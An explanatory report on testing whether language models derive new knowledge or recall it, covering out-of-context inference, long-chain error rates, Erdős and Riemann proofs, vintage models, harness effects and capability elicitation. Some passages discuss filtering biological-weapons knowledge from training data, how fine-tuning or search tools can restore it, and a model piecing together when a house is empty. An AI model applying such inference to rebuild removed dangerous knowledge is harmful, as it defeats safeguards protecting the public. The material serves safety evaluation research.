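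Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, either gave Gemini 1.5 Flash facts in its prompt or fine-tuned it on the same facts and then questioned it without them in the prompt. On the invented celebrities from Berglund's study, the model reversed almost all the facts correctly when they were in the prompt, but almost none when it had to rely on its weights.

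A larger test used real facts about animals and objects, but with nonsense words in place of the nouns, verbs and adjectives so that the model couldn't rely on anything it had learned before. One question, in effect, tested whether the model concluded that gruds are rony after being told that gruds are abmes and abmes are rony. Having the facts in the prompt helped here too, but less. It hardly helped when the model had to work out the properties of a category from a single fact about it, and fine-tuning also did badly on those questions.

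Lampinen and colleagues then had a model read the training documents and write out reversals and other conclusions, which they added to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model improved greatly, and in many cases it did better than the original model with all the facts in its prompt. It received no new outside information. The extra computing let it store answers that could already be derived from the documents.

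A wrong answer from memory doesn't show that a model can't draw a conclusion. Testers should also ask the question again with the premises in the prompt. If the model then succeeds, its difficulty was in bringing the facts together, and a user might overcome it by asking the model to list what it knows about the subject first.

### Inferring a fact that no document states

In all these experiments, the training text stated each premise outright. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model could learn a fact from indirect clues scattered across thousands of documents. They were concerned that if developers deleted dangerous facts from training data but left clues to them, a model could still infer those facts.

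They called this ability inductive out-of-context reasoning. It is inductive because the model has to draw one conclusion from many observations, and out-of-context because none of those observations is in the prompt.

In the best-known of five tasks, researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 25,225 statements about five unnamed places. One statement might give the distance between "City 50337" and Sydney as 16,900 km. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km from the unnamed place, and the researchers added random errors to the distances. No document said that City 50337 was Paris. They then asked the model to name the city without writing out any reasoning. Across the five places and ten training runs, it was right 56% of the time. It could also use what it had inferred to answer other questions. When asked what people eat there, it gave the correct dish an average probability of 57%, even though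 the wrong choices were foods from neighbouring countries.

The other four tasks had the same structure:

| Task | Training examples | What the model had to infer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Single coin flips | How biased each coin was | Accuracy was low, but models trained on a 70% coin and an 80% coin usually gave measurably different answers |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of 19 arithmetic functions | The definition of each function | Models could write most of the simple definitions but struggled with more complex ones |
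| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs of two functions, with no names attached | Which two functions were in use | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s were odd or even | Each hidden value | GPT-3.5 gave the right value an average probability of 80% |

For most questions, the researchers checked how often a model gave the same answer about a different unknown city, coin or function. It gave the right answer more often when asked about the right one, so lucky guessing doesn't explain these results. The coin task also shows that the models drew on many documents at once. Telling a 70% coin from an 80% coin with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, and each flip was a separate observation. The researchers compared the probabilities that the models gave and could tell which coin a model had trained on for 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all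 8 versions of GPT-4.

The function task produced an exception to the reversal curse. The models had only seen inputs followed by outputs, but could also work backwards from an output to its input. Treutlein and colleagues think this is because the models already knew how to invert simple functions. But when a question required applying one inferred function to the result of another, the models beat the baseline by only 6%.

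This experiment makes it hard to separate what a model has stored from what it could derive. The training data never identified City 50337, so in some sense the model derived its identity. But Treutlein and colleagues think it probably did so during training. If so, the finished model stores the answer, as AlphaZero stores its skill at chess. A developer who searched the training data would not find a statement that City 50337 is Paris, and would have to ask the model the right question to discover that it had learned this.

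GPT-3.5 did worse when Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 clues in its prompt instead of training it on them. Lampinen and colleagues found the opposite, but their task was very different. Their model had to apply a few exact statements in a new way, whereas GPT-3.5 had to find a pattern in noisy or partial clues, and was trained on up to 32,000 of them for a single question. Treutlein and colleagues also didn't let GPT-3.5 reason in writing about the clues in its prompt. Training may be better for learning faint patterns across many documents, and a prompt may be better for reasoning precisely from a few facts, though neither study tested this explanation directly.

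GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both. This suggests that larger models are better at such inferences, though the two models may also have differed in design and training. The results were unreliable even though Treutlein and colleagues had built datasets full of relevant clues. They thought the models of 2024, which are now old, were unlikely to infer anything dangerous in this way, because that would require much more complex reasoning. The experiment still shows that deleting every statement of a fact doesn't guarantee that a model won't learn it.

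### The arithmetic of long chains

Written reasoning lets a model get past the limits of a single pass, but each written step can introduce a mistake. Suppose each step is correct with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and any mistake ruins the answer. A chain of *n* steps then succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 95% per step, a ten-step chain succeeds about 60% of the time.

| Reliability of each step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps | Longest chain that succeeds at least half the time |
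|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | 6 steps |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 13 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 68 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 692 steps |

The length in the last column is roughly 0.69/(1 − *p*), so halving the error rate about doubles the length of the chain a model can manage. A small gain in reliability can therefore make long derivations possible. If a new model raises its score on single-step questions from 95% to 99%, its chance of solving a 50-step problem rises from about 8% to about 61%. A tester who asks only single-step questions would see a gain of four points and could easily overlook the larger one. Proofs like those that OpenAI reports for open mathematical problems may need many more than 50 steps.

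Real models don't fit the formula exactly. Many can correct their own mistakes. If a model with 95% reliability per step repairs half of its errors, its effective reliability rises to 97.5%, and it completes about 78% of ten-step chains. Errors may also cluster. If a model fails every step on 5% of problems and makes no mistakes on the rest, it completes 95% of ten-step chains, even though its average reliability per step is also 95%.

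The formula can also be too optimistic. In Khandelwal and Pavlick's test, o4-mini got 18% of the combined questions wrong even though it answered all the component questions correctly. Multiplying its success rates on those components would have predicted almost no failures. Testers using the formula should therefore measure how often a model gets each step right within a longer chain, where it must also decide which fact to look up next.

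## How can derivation be told apart from recall?

A correct answer doesn't show whether a model worked it out or recalled it from training. Balesni and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing the people and places in their questions. Invented facts can't test a model on real scientific discoveries, so researchers who want to do that have to keep the answer from the model in some other way. They can ask a question that is still unanswered, or one that was answered only after the model's training data ends. They can also filter the answer out of the data before training, or try to remove it from the finished model by unlearning.

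### Open problems

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why models that had memorized nearly everything people have written had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. The question troubled many people who believed models held large untapped abilities. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025) quotes him as saying that even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom, and see a cure. Swanson had made this kind of connection between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome.

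The economist Tyler Cowen, who co-writes the blog, joked in 2023 that the models probably had made such discoveries and "we just haven't asked them". By 2025 he was less sure, and Patel reported that he had heard no good answer. The software engineer Goedecke notes that models didn't seem even to have proposed promising ideas for people to test, as one might expect them to. One explanation he offers is that nobody has yet built a harness to bring the right pieces of latent knowledge together, and he had seen little serious work on one.

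Since then, mathematics has supplied most of the evidence, partly because a proof is easier to check than a proposed cure. But a problem listed as "open" may already have a published solution that the people keeping the list don't know of. In October 2025, as Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026) recounts, OpenAI claimed that a model had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the main catalogue of these problems, pointed out within days that the model had found solutions already in print, so the result, though useful, was retrieval rather than derivation.

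Seven months later, Bloom was an author on a paper confirming a real result. OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős asked the question in 1946, and mathematicians had worked on it for nearly 80 years.

### FrontierMath Erdős

When a company announces its successes but not its failures, outsiders can't work out its success rate. The mathematician Terence Tao complained about this in a 2026 lecture, and added that companies often leave out the cost, the amount of human help, and how much of a solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom built the benchmark in *FrontierMath Erdős* for the research organization Epoch AI to address these complaints. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026. He picked those he thought most interesting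 and difficult, and required that a human solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and no human guidance. It has no internet access, but it can run code and search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. A separate program then checks that the submission proves exactly the given statement, without extra assumptions.

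A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch also gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and some changes to the harness. Across all attempts it solved five conjectures:

| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
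| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The further attempts brought the total cost to over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. They don't count towards the official score, but they help tell derivation from recall. Adamczewski and Bloom think, after what they call a superficial examination, that the six disproofs of problem 74 contain three different arguments, and that the four proofs of problem 126 also contain three. A model reciting a memorized proof would be unlikely to vary it like this. The two disproofs of problem 1 are essentially the same, which is consistent with either recall or derivation.

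Problem 1 probably stayed open longer than any other Erdős problem. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. Two examples are {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7}, and the second has a smaller largest member. Erdős conjectured in the early 1930s that the largest member of such a set with *n* members is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Powers of two give a fraction of one half, and the best construction mathematicians had found gave about 0.22. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that large enough sets can make the fraction as small as you like. Its answer to Problem 74 was also the opposite of what Erdős and his co-authors had suspected, so Astra can't have reached either answer by repeating what experts believed.

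Adamczewski and Bloom accept that these proofs might only recombine known techniques. They describe a range, from reproducing a published solution to combining known methods in ways that count as research, and warn that experts need time to judge where a proof belongs. Many of the Erdős problems that AI systems solved earlier were obscure and needed only a straightforward change to a well-known method. This matters a great deal for judging a model's creativity. But a proof that recombines old techniques is still evidence of derivation if nobody had already made the combination, and a small change to a known method counts as a short derivation.

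The offline papers are a bigger complication, because Astra may have taken some premises from them and not from its weights. Giving models the same papers had made no difference to their accuracy on an earlier set of open conjectures, but those were different problems. Strictly speaking, the benchmark shows what Astra could work out from its stored knowledge and the papers combined.

The zeros are weaker evidence than the successes, because a model could find a correct argument and still run out of money while translating it into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that OpenAI's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet written in Lean. According to the benchmark's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős*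 (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. OpenAI's release that month accounted for many of them.

### OpenAI's manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, covering 372 groups of related results, by a model it had not released. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. The 372 groups equal about 9% of the number of problems, but the model's actual success rate could be higher or lower, because OpenAI may have left out lesser solutions and some of the published ones are partial or wrong. According to the count in *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the company claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 groups and solutions to special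 cases for another 27%.

OpenAI withdrew three preprints less than a day after publication, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, and OpenAI revised 14 more. About 42% of the main results have a complete Lean proof, but four days after the release, Leech and colleagues pointed out that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be right or repairable. He worries about the proofs without Lean versions, as Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026)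 reports.

If the results hold up, the model derived a great deal with fairly modest resources. OpenAI says the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this computing cost $100 to $1,000. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, meaning a model working on its own with tools. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists two exceptions to the standard procedure, a result on the Riemann zeta function and a proof of part of the Hodge conjecture.

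Outsiders can't check the claim about prompts, because OpenAI released the prompts and shortened summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results. A prompt can contain much of the answer, for instance by naming the technique that works. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating the single-prompt claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results. He also wants the company to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. For now, the manuscripts are good evidence that an AI system can reach answers that weren't in the literature, but weaker evidence that it needs little help.

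They may also bear on Patel's question, which was about noticing a connection rather than solving a problem someone had set. Infobae reports that several mathematicians doubt whether anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions, which were very specific or ran against expert opinion. They suspect the model posed these questions itself. OpenAI didn't answer Scientific American's question about this. In FrontierMath Erdős, by contrast, a person had found every question in advance. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work finding the right lemma to prove is often much harder than proving it.

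### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the year's most famous result, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with an internal version of Claude. Bernhard Riemann posed the hypothesis in 1859. It states that the zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed, equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is ½. Alpöge initially released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without a conventional paper.

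The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that his theorem was identical to Mathlib's statement, and several proof checkers accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that using several checkers matters because Lean has had bugs, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in versions that different people wrote in different languages.

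The hypothesis is therefore almost certainly true. The certificate covers the classical hypothesis, while Alpöge also claims a more general version. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that by December no journal had published a complete human-readable account, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize.

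A proof checker can establish that an argument is valid, but not how anyone arrived at it. Alpöge says that he steered the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. The result therefore shows what Claude could do with an expert choosing the direction, which may have been the hardest part, but not that Claude would have found the proof alone. It's also unclear how far the proof builds on existing work. Early reviewers say it draws on a wide range of modern number theory, and that a central idea is to carry over methods from the Weil conjectures, a set of statements that mathematicians proved decades ago.

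Anthropic had not expected this. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in August the company said it was working on the problem with Claude but didn't think Claude's methods would lead to a proof. The company may have been right about those methods, or about the model it had at the time.

### Answers that are known but unpublished

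An unpublished solution can circulate for some time while a problem is still officially open. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that, hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a rival 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had used no AI. Masullo had shared the draft with other mathematicians months earlier, though this is no reason to think that Claude had seen it.

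OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem led to a dispute of this kind. The problem asks whether the equations that describe moving fluids always have well-behaved solutions, and OpenAI released a solution in September 2026. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on the same problem using OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude. According to ETV Bharat, Buckmaster said that OpenAI reached its answer by the route he and Alpöge had been following. The two alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this but acknowledges that it took up the problem after hearing that rivals were close.

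If the allegation were true, the model would have started with part of the derivation already done. The published proof doesn't easily settle the matter. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code probably does solve the problem. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs, in which case neither necessarily shows how the system first solved the problem.

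Anthropic met a similar objection in biology. Reuters reported in September 2026 that, according to the company, Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times reported that a research group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Both accounts could be true. Claude may still have done much of the reasoning if the group gave it raw observations, but it had little left to derive if the group gave it conclusions. Judging such a claim requires the full record of what users and researchers typed in. Anything in the prompt counts toward the budget *B*, whether or not it has been published.

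The First Proof project deliberately uses problems with unpublished answers, which mathematicians contribute from their own research after solving them with short proofs they have never posted online. Adamczewski and Bloom report that in the second round the organizers ran four AI systems themselves, and thirty referees judged the proofs without knowing who or what had written them. At least one system received a passing grade on seven of the ten problems. Failure is more informative here than on an open problem because a short proof is known to exist. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), on an earlier set of ten, notes that at least a couple of those problems had been open for years before their authors solved them. The drawbacks are that experts must grade the proofs of every new system, and that the problems stop being secret once the organizers publish the answers.

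### Discoveries made after the training data ends

Researchers can also test a model on a discovery made after the model's training data ends. They know the answer and roughly what information the discoverers had. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggests choosing a recent discovery and seeing whether the model starts to generate the right questions about it. He compares this to testing a model on a modern equivalent of special relativity.

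Derivation is hard to tell apart from recall, as Wolf says, because developers train models on nearly everything. Few major discoveries fall between a new model's training cutoff and the test. One solution is to train a model only on old text. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested using text only up to 1911 and seeing whether the model arrives at general relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

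People call such systems vintage models. A large one is talkie, which Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released in 2026. It has 13 billion parameters and learned from English text published before 1931. Its makers tested whether it could write Python, a programming language first released in 1991, after seeing a few example programs in the prompt. It did far worse than a similar model trained on modern text, but it could write some very simple programs, mostly single lines or small variations on the examples. In one case, given a function that encoded messages by shifting each letter along the alphabet, it changed an addition to a subtraction to produce the decoding function.

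That is a real derivation, because no text from 1930 contains Python, but it's a very short one. It resembles the reversals that models manage when the facts are in the prompt, and it's far simpler than deriving general relativity. Talkie's weakness doesn't show that larger models can't do better, since the surviving text from before 1931 is limited and little of it concerns anything like programming. A vintage model may fail to rediscover a theory simply because the model is weak.

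Success would raise the opposite worry, that later text had leaked into the training data. Libraries sometimes give a modern reprint the date of the original, and an old book may carry a new introduction or footnotes. An earlier version of talkie could describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933. Its makers therefore built a filter to find documents containing anachronisms, but the released version can still give some details of the Second World War. They also measured how well the model predicted short descriptions of historical events from different years, because a model with clean data should make larger errors on events after its cutoff.

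These checks reveal general leakage, but a claim of rediscovery needs a narrower check. A model that cannot name any president after 1930 may still have been trained on a misdated physics textbook. Testers should search the training data for names, terms and equations connected with the discovery, and ask the model about each before the trial. Post-training can also introduce later knowledge if developers use a modern model to write examples or grade answers.

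The testers' hindsight is harder to remove. If they give a model the two groups of articles that Swanson compared and ask whether they suggest a treatment, they have already made the most important choice, which is what to compare. A fairer test would mix those articles with thousands of others from the same years and count the false connections the model proposes along with the true one.

### Filtering the answer out of the data

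Developers can also remove a subject from the training data and keep everything else, instead of relying on dates. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* because they wanted open-weight models that would lack knowledge useful for biological weapons even after somebody tampered with them. They used a list of terms to find documents that might be relevant, then a trained classifier to choose which of those to remove. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and some on the full set.

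The filtered models did about as well as guessing on multiple-choice questions that serve as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on relevant text, but the models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens. Safeguards that developers add after training had usually failed within a few dozen steps, and the best one tested lasted less than a tenth as long as the filtering. This resistance suggests that the knowledge was missing, since a model with merely suppressed knowledge tends to recover it quickly.

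When the researchers supplied relevant material in the prompt, as a search tool would, the filtered models could still use it, so filtering had removed facts but not the ability to reason with them. A filtered model might therefore be safe without internet access but not with a search engine, and the developer of an open-weight model can't control which tools people connect to it.

Filtering out facts also removes a conclusion that follows from them only if the model can't reach it another way. The family's assistant could work out when the house is empty on Thursdays from the swimming lesson, the card game and the hospital shifts. Suppose it also stores readings from the electricity meter, which fall every Thursday afternoon. Deleting the card game blocks the first route, but the assistant could still use the meter readings. To rule out the conclusion, the family would have to remove at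 least one premise from every route, and it can only do so for the routes it has thought of.

In science, many of the premises are ordinary textbook knowledge that no filter for dangerous subjects would or should catch. Treutlein and colleagues also found that a model could infer a deleted fact from clues spread across its training documents. So a model might, in principle, rebuild some of what a filter removed. *Deep Ignorance* gives little reason to think its own models could, but those models were small, and the main tests used short questions and weren't designed to measure what a much stronger model could work out over days.

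Filtering makes some derivations longer, so this protection could weaken as models become more reliable and can complete longer derivations. Suppose a model needs three steps to reach an answer when it stores the key facts, and 43 when it has to rebuild them. If each step is 95% reliable, filtering cuts its chance of success from 86% to 11%. If each step is 99.9% reliable, filtering cuts it only from 99.7% to about 96%. The numbers are invented and real errors aren't independent, but the example illustrates why a result for one model may not hold for its successors.

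### Unlearning as a test of derivation

Few researchers can afford to train a large model from scratch for each question. *Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes removing a known result from a finished model and asking the model to derive it again. In an ablation, researchers remove one part of a system to learn what depends on it. The paper reports no experiment.

Testers first choose a target, such as a theorem of moderate difficulty. They list what Yang calls its forget-closure, which includes every statement and paraphrase of the theorem, its proofs, the intermediate lemmas, and the chains of facts from which a model could reconstruct it. They apply unlearning to the whole list, then check that the material is gone by asking indirect questions, examining the model's internal calculations, and seeing whether a little fine-tuning brings it back. They also confirm that unrelated abilities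 have survived. They then give the model some permitted axioms and tools and ask it to derive the theorem. A proof assistant such as Lean checks the result. Yang suggests a similar trial with a well-known text-search algorithm, with hidden test cases to check the model's program.

He argues that even a small pilot would be decisive. If the model finds the theorem again, it can construct knowledge, and if it fails, the experiment exposes a limit. Both inferences require the unlearning to have removed exactly the right things, which current methods don't appear to do. *Can Large Language Models Truly Forget Scientific Claims?* introduces *SciUnlearn*, a benchmark that tests whether models can forget scientific claims that later work has retracted or revised. Existing methods suppressed the claims on the surface but failed to remove the knowledge. A model treated this way might "rediscover"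 a theorem by remembering it, and even a flawless Lean proof wouldn't show whether the model had derived the theorem or recalled it.

Better unlearning would create the reverse problem, because removing everything that leads to a result may remove the means of deriving it. Suppose testers want to know whether a model can find the factors of 10403. They would certainly remove the statement that 101 × 103 = 10403, and they might also remove the shortcut through 102² − 1, but the model could still find the factors by trial division. If they then removed division, the model would probably fail, but only because it lacked an ordinary skill. The closure has no natural end if taken literally, since the axioms of arithmetic also entail the factorization. Yang avoids this by permitting some axioms and tools, but somebody still has to decide which lemmas to leave in, and that decision largely determines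 how hard the task is.

Multi-hop questions create a related difficulty. Yang cites studies in which models rebuilt a supposedly forgotten fact through another chain of reasoning. Rebuilding a missing fact from other stored facts is derivation, but Yang's checks would treat it as leakage, and developers who use unlearning for safety reasonably count it as a failure. If testers keep removing material until the model can no longer do it, they will have deleted the ability they set out to measure. They would learn more by removing the lemmas in stages and recording, at each stage, whether the model still succeeds and how many tokens it needs.

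Such an experiment would also need a comparison with a model that was never trained on the result. Researchers could train two small models on the same data, but remove every document about the theorem from one model's set, then apply unlearning to the other model. If the unlearned model finds the theorem much faster than the filtered one, or relearns it after far less fine-tuning, it is probably recalling the theorem. If the two need about the same number of steps, the unlearned model's success is better evidence of derivation.

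## How much more can a finished model do with better prompts, tools and computing time?

Researchers can also look for untested ability by keeping a finished model's weights fixed while varying its prompt, tools or computing budget, and measuring how much its scores change. The change has ranged from almost nothing to tens of percentage points, depending on the task and how restrictive the first set-up was.

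In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI call such improvements non-model gains because they come from neither pretraining nor standard post-training. They divide these gains into inference gain, systems gain and asset gain.

Inference gain comes from using more computing time while the model answers. Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini when it used a technique called recursive self-aggregation. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, generally the stronger model, on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

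Systems gain comes from what people build around a model, including tools, elaborate prompts and teams of cooperating copies. It can also come from light fine-tuning for a narrow purpose, so the weights may change a little. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which connects a language model to a code browser and a debugger, was the first system of this kind to find a previously unknown software flaw.

Asset gain comes from something the developer and its testers don't have, such as classified data, specialized hardware or a government's expertise. A burglar who had watched the family's house for a month could give the assistant notes that the friend who tested it never saw. Goemans and colleagues say this gain is very hard to estimate because the assets are secret.

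### One sentence in the prompt

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, 2022) showed that InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 already in use and trained to follow instructions, was much better at arithmetic than its scores suggested. Putting "Let's think step by step" before each answer, with no change to the model's weights, raised its accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of word problems that take several steps. On GSM8K, a harder set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 40.7%.

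This is called chain-of-thought prompting, and it works for the same reason that written steps helped with two-hop questions. With it, InstructGPT could solve nearly four-fifths of the MultiArith problems without further training in arithmetic. A tester who asked for immediate answers would have recorded that it solved only a fifth.

Other researchers soon had a program search for the prompt that made correct reasoning most probable, as *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) describes. The program settled on a longer sentence about working step by step to be sure of the right answer, which raised the scores to 82.0% and 43.0%. Those gains were only about three points on one test and two on the other, so the earlier prompt had already produced most of the improvement that wording of this kind could give InstructGPT. Developers have since trained reasoning models to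 write out their steps without being asked, so testers no longer need to know the trick.

### Converting gains into training compute

It is hard to say whether 60 points on MultiArith is a bigger improvement than 10 points on a test of medicine. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, offer a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement from a bigger training run. The calculation has four steps:

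1. Measure the score of a model trained with an amount of computing *C*, without the enhancement.
2. Measure its score with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the computing *C*′ needed to train a model that reaches the second score without the enhancement.
4. Divide *C*′ by *C*.

One example compares two sizes of GPT-3 on GSM8K. Researchers trained a second copy of the smaller model, with about 6 billion parameters, as a verifier that estimates whether a proposed solution is correct. The smaller model then wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and the verifier picked the one it rated most likely to be correct. Together they beat the 175-billion-parameter model, which had been trained on the same 7,500 problems but answered without a verifier. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much computing to train, so the compute-equivalent gain is more than 26. Training the verifier took about 0.05%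 as much computing as the original training run, but each answer took about 200 times as much as before, because the system had to write and grade 100 solutions.

Most of the enhancements Davidson and colleagues examined had a gain above 5, and some had one above 20. The fine-tuning they required typically took less than 1% of the original training compute, so far more people can afford to improve a model this way than to train one.

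The unit has serious weaknesses, which Davidson and colleagues discuss. A gain of 20 on one benchmark doesn't make a model as good overall as one trained with 20 times the compute. Toolformer, a model that researchers taught to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, had a gain above 20 in mathematics but none in translation, even though it had a translation tool. A gain can also be large because bigger models do no better on the test. If ten times the training compute would add nothing to a score, any technique that adds a single point gets a very large gain. The unit has no meaning when a harness lets a model do something that no bare model can do, such as run an experiment on laboratory equipment.

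Davidson and colleagues also ran no experiments and relied on published results, whose authors had reason to choose flattering benchmarks. When Davidson and colleagues checked chain-of-thought prompting against data from newer models, they found smaller gains than the factor of about 9 in their main estimate.

The same caution applies to Goemans and colleagues' suggestion that restricted data might be very valuable. They cite a survey by Davidson and colleagues for the claim that specialized data can improve a model as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute. The closest match in the survey is Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM fine-tuned on scientific papers with their formulas intact. A direct comparison of model sizes puts its gain in mathematics at the equivalent of more than 67 times the training compute. The estimates in the thousands depend on a simple extrapolation, and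 Davidson and colleagues say some of these seem implausibly high.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Players must work out the rules and the goal by experimenting, and they score higher if they use fewer actions. People can solve all of the games. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 7.8%.

In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI blames GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on the harness, the software that ran the model during the test. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest part. OpenAI reran the public games,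 this time keeping the reasoning and using compaction, which replaces old material with a summary. The score on those games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

OpenAI had a commercial interest in this result, and the post recommends its own software. But ARC Prize, the organization that runs the benchmark, later found a similar effect with GPT-6 Astra. It tested Astra with its Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and with a Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's features for retaining reasoning and compacting long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both sets of scores on a semi-private set of games, at different levels of reasoning effort:

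| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra scored far higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The adapter runs were also cheaper. In games it solved with both harnesses, Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and finished about 3.7 times as fast. In the Standard runs, Astra apparently used much of its computing to reconstruct what it had already worked out.

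ARC Prize sees the Standard harness as a way to compare models from different companies under identical, minimal conditions, and the adapter as a way to test how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. It thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. People who want to know what a model could do need the higher score, since customers can use the developer's features too.

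Comparing scores from different harnesses can be very misleading. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra's best was 62.7%. Changing the harness accounted for 37 points of the apparent 92-point gain.

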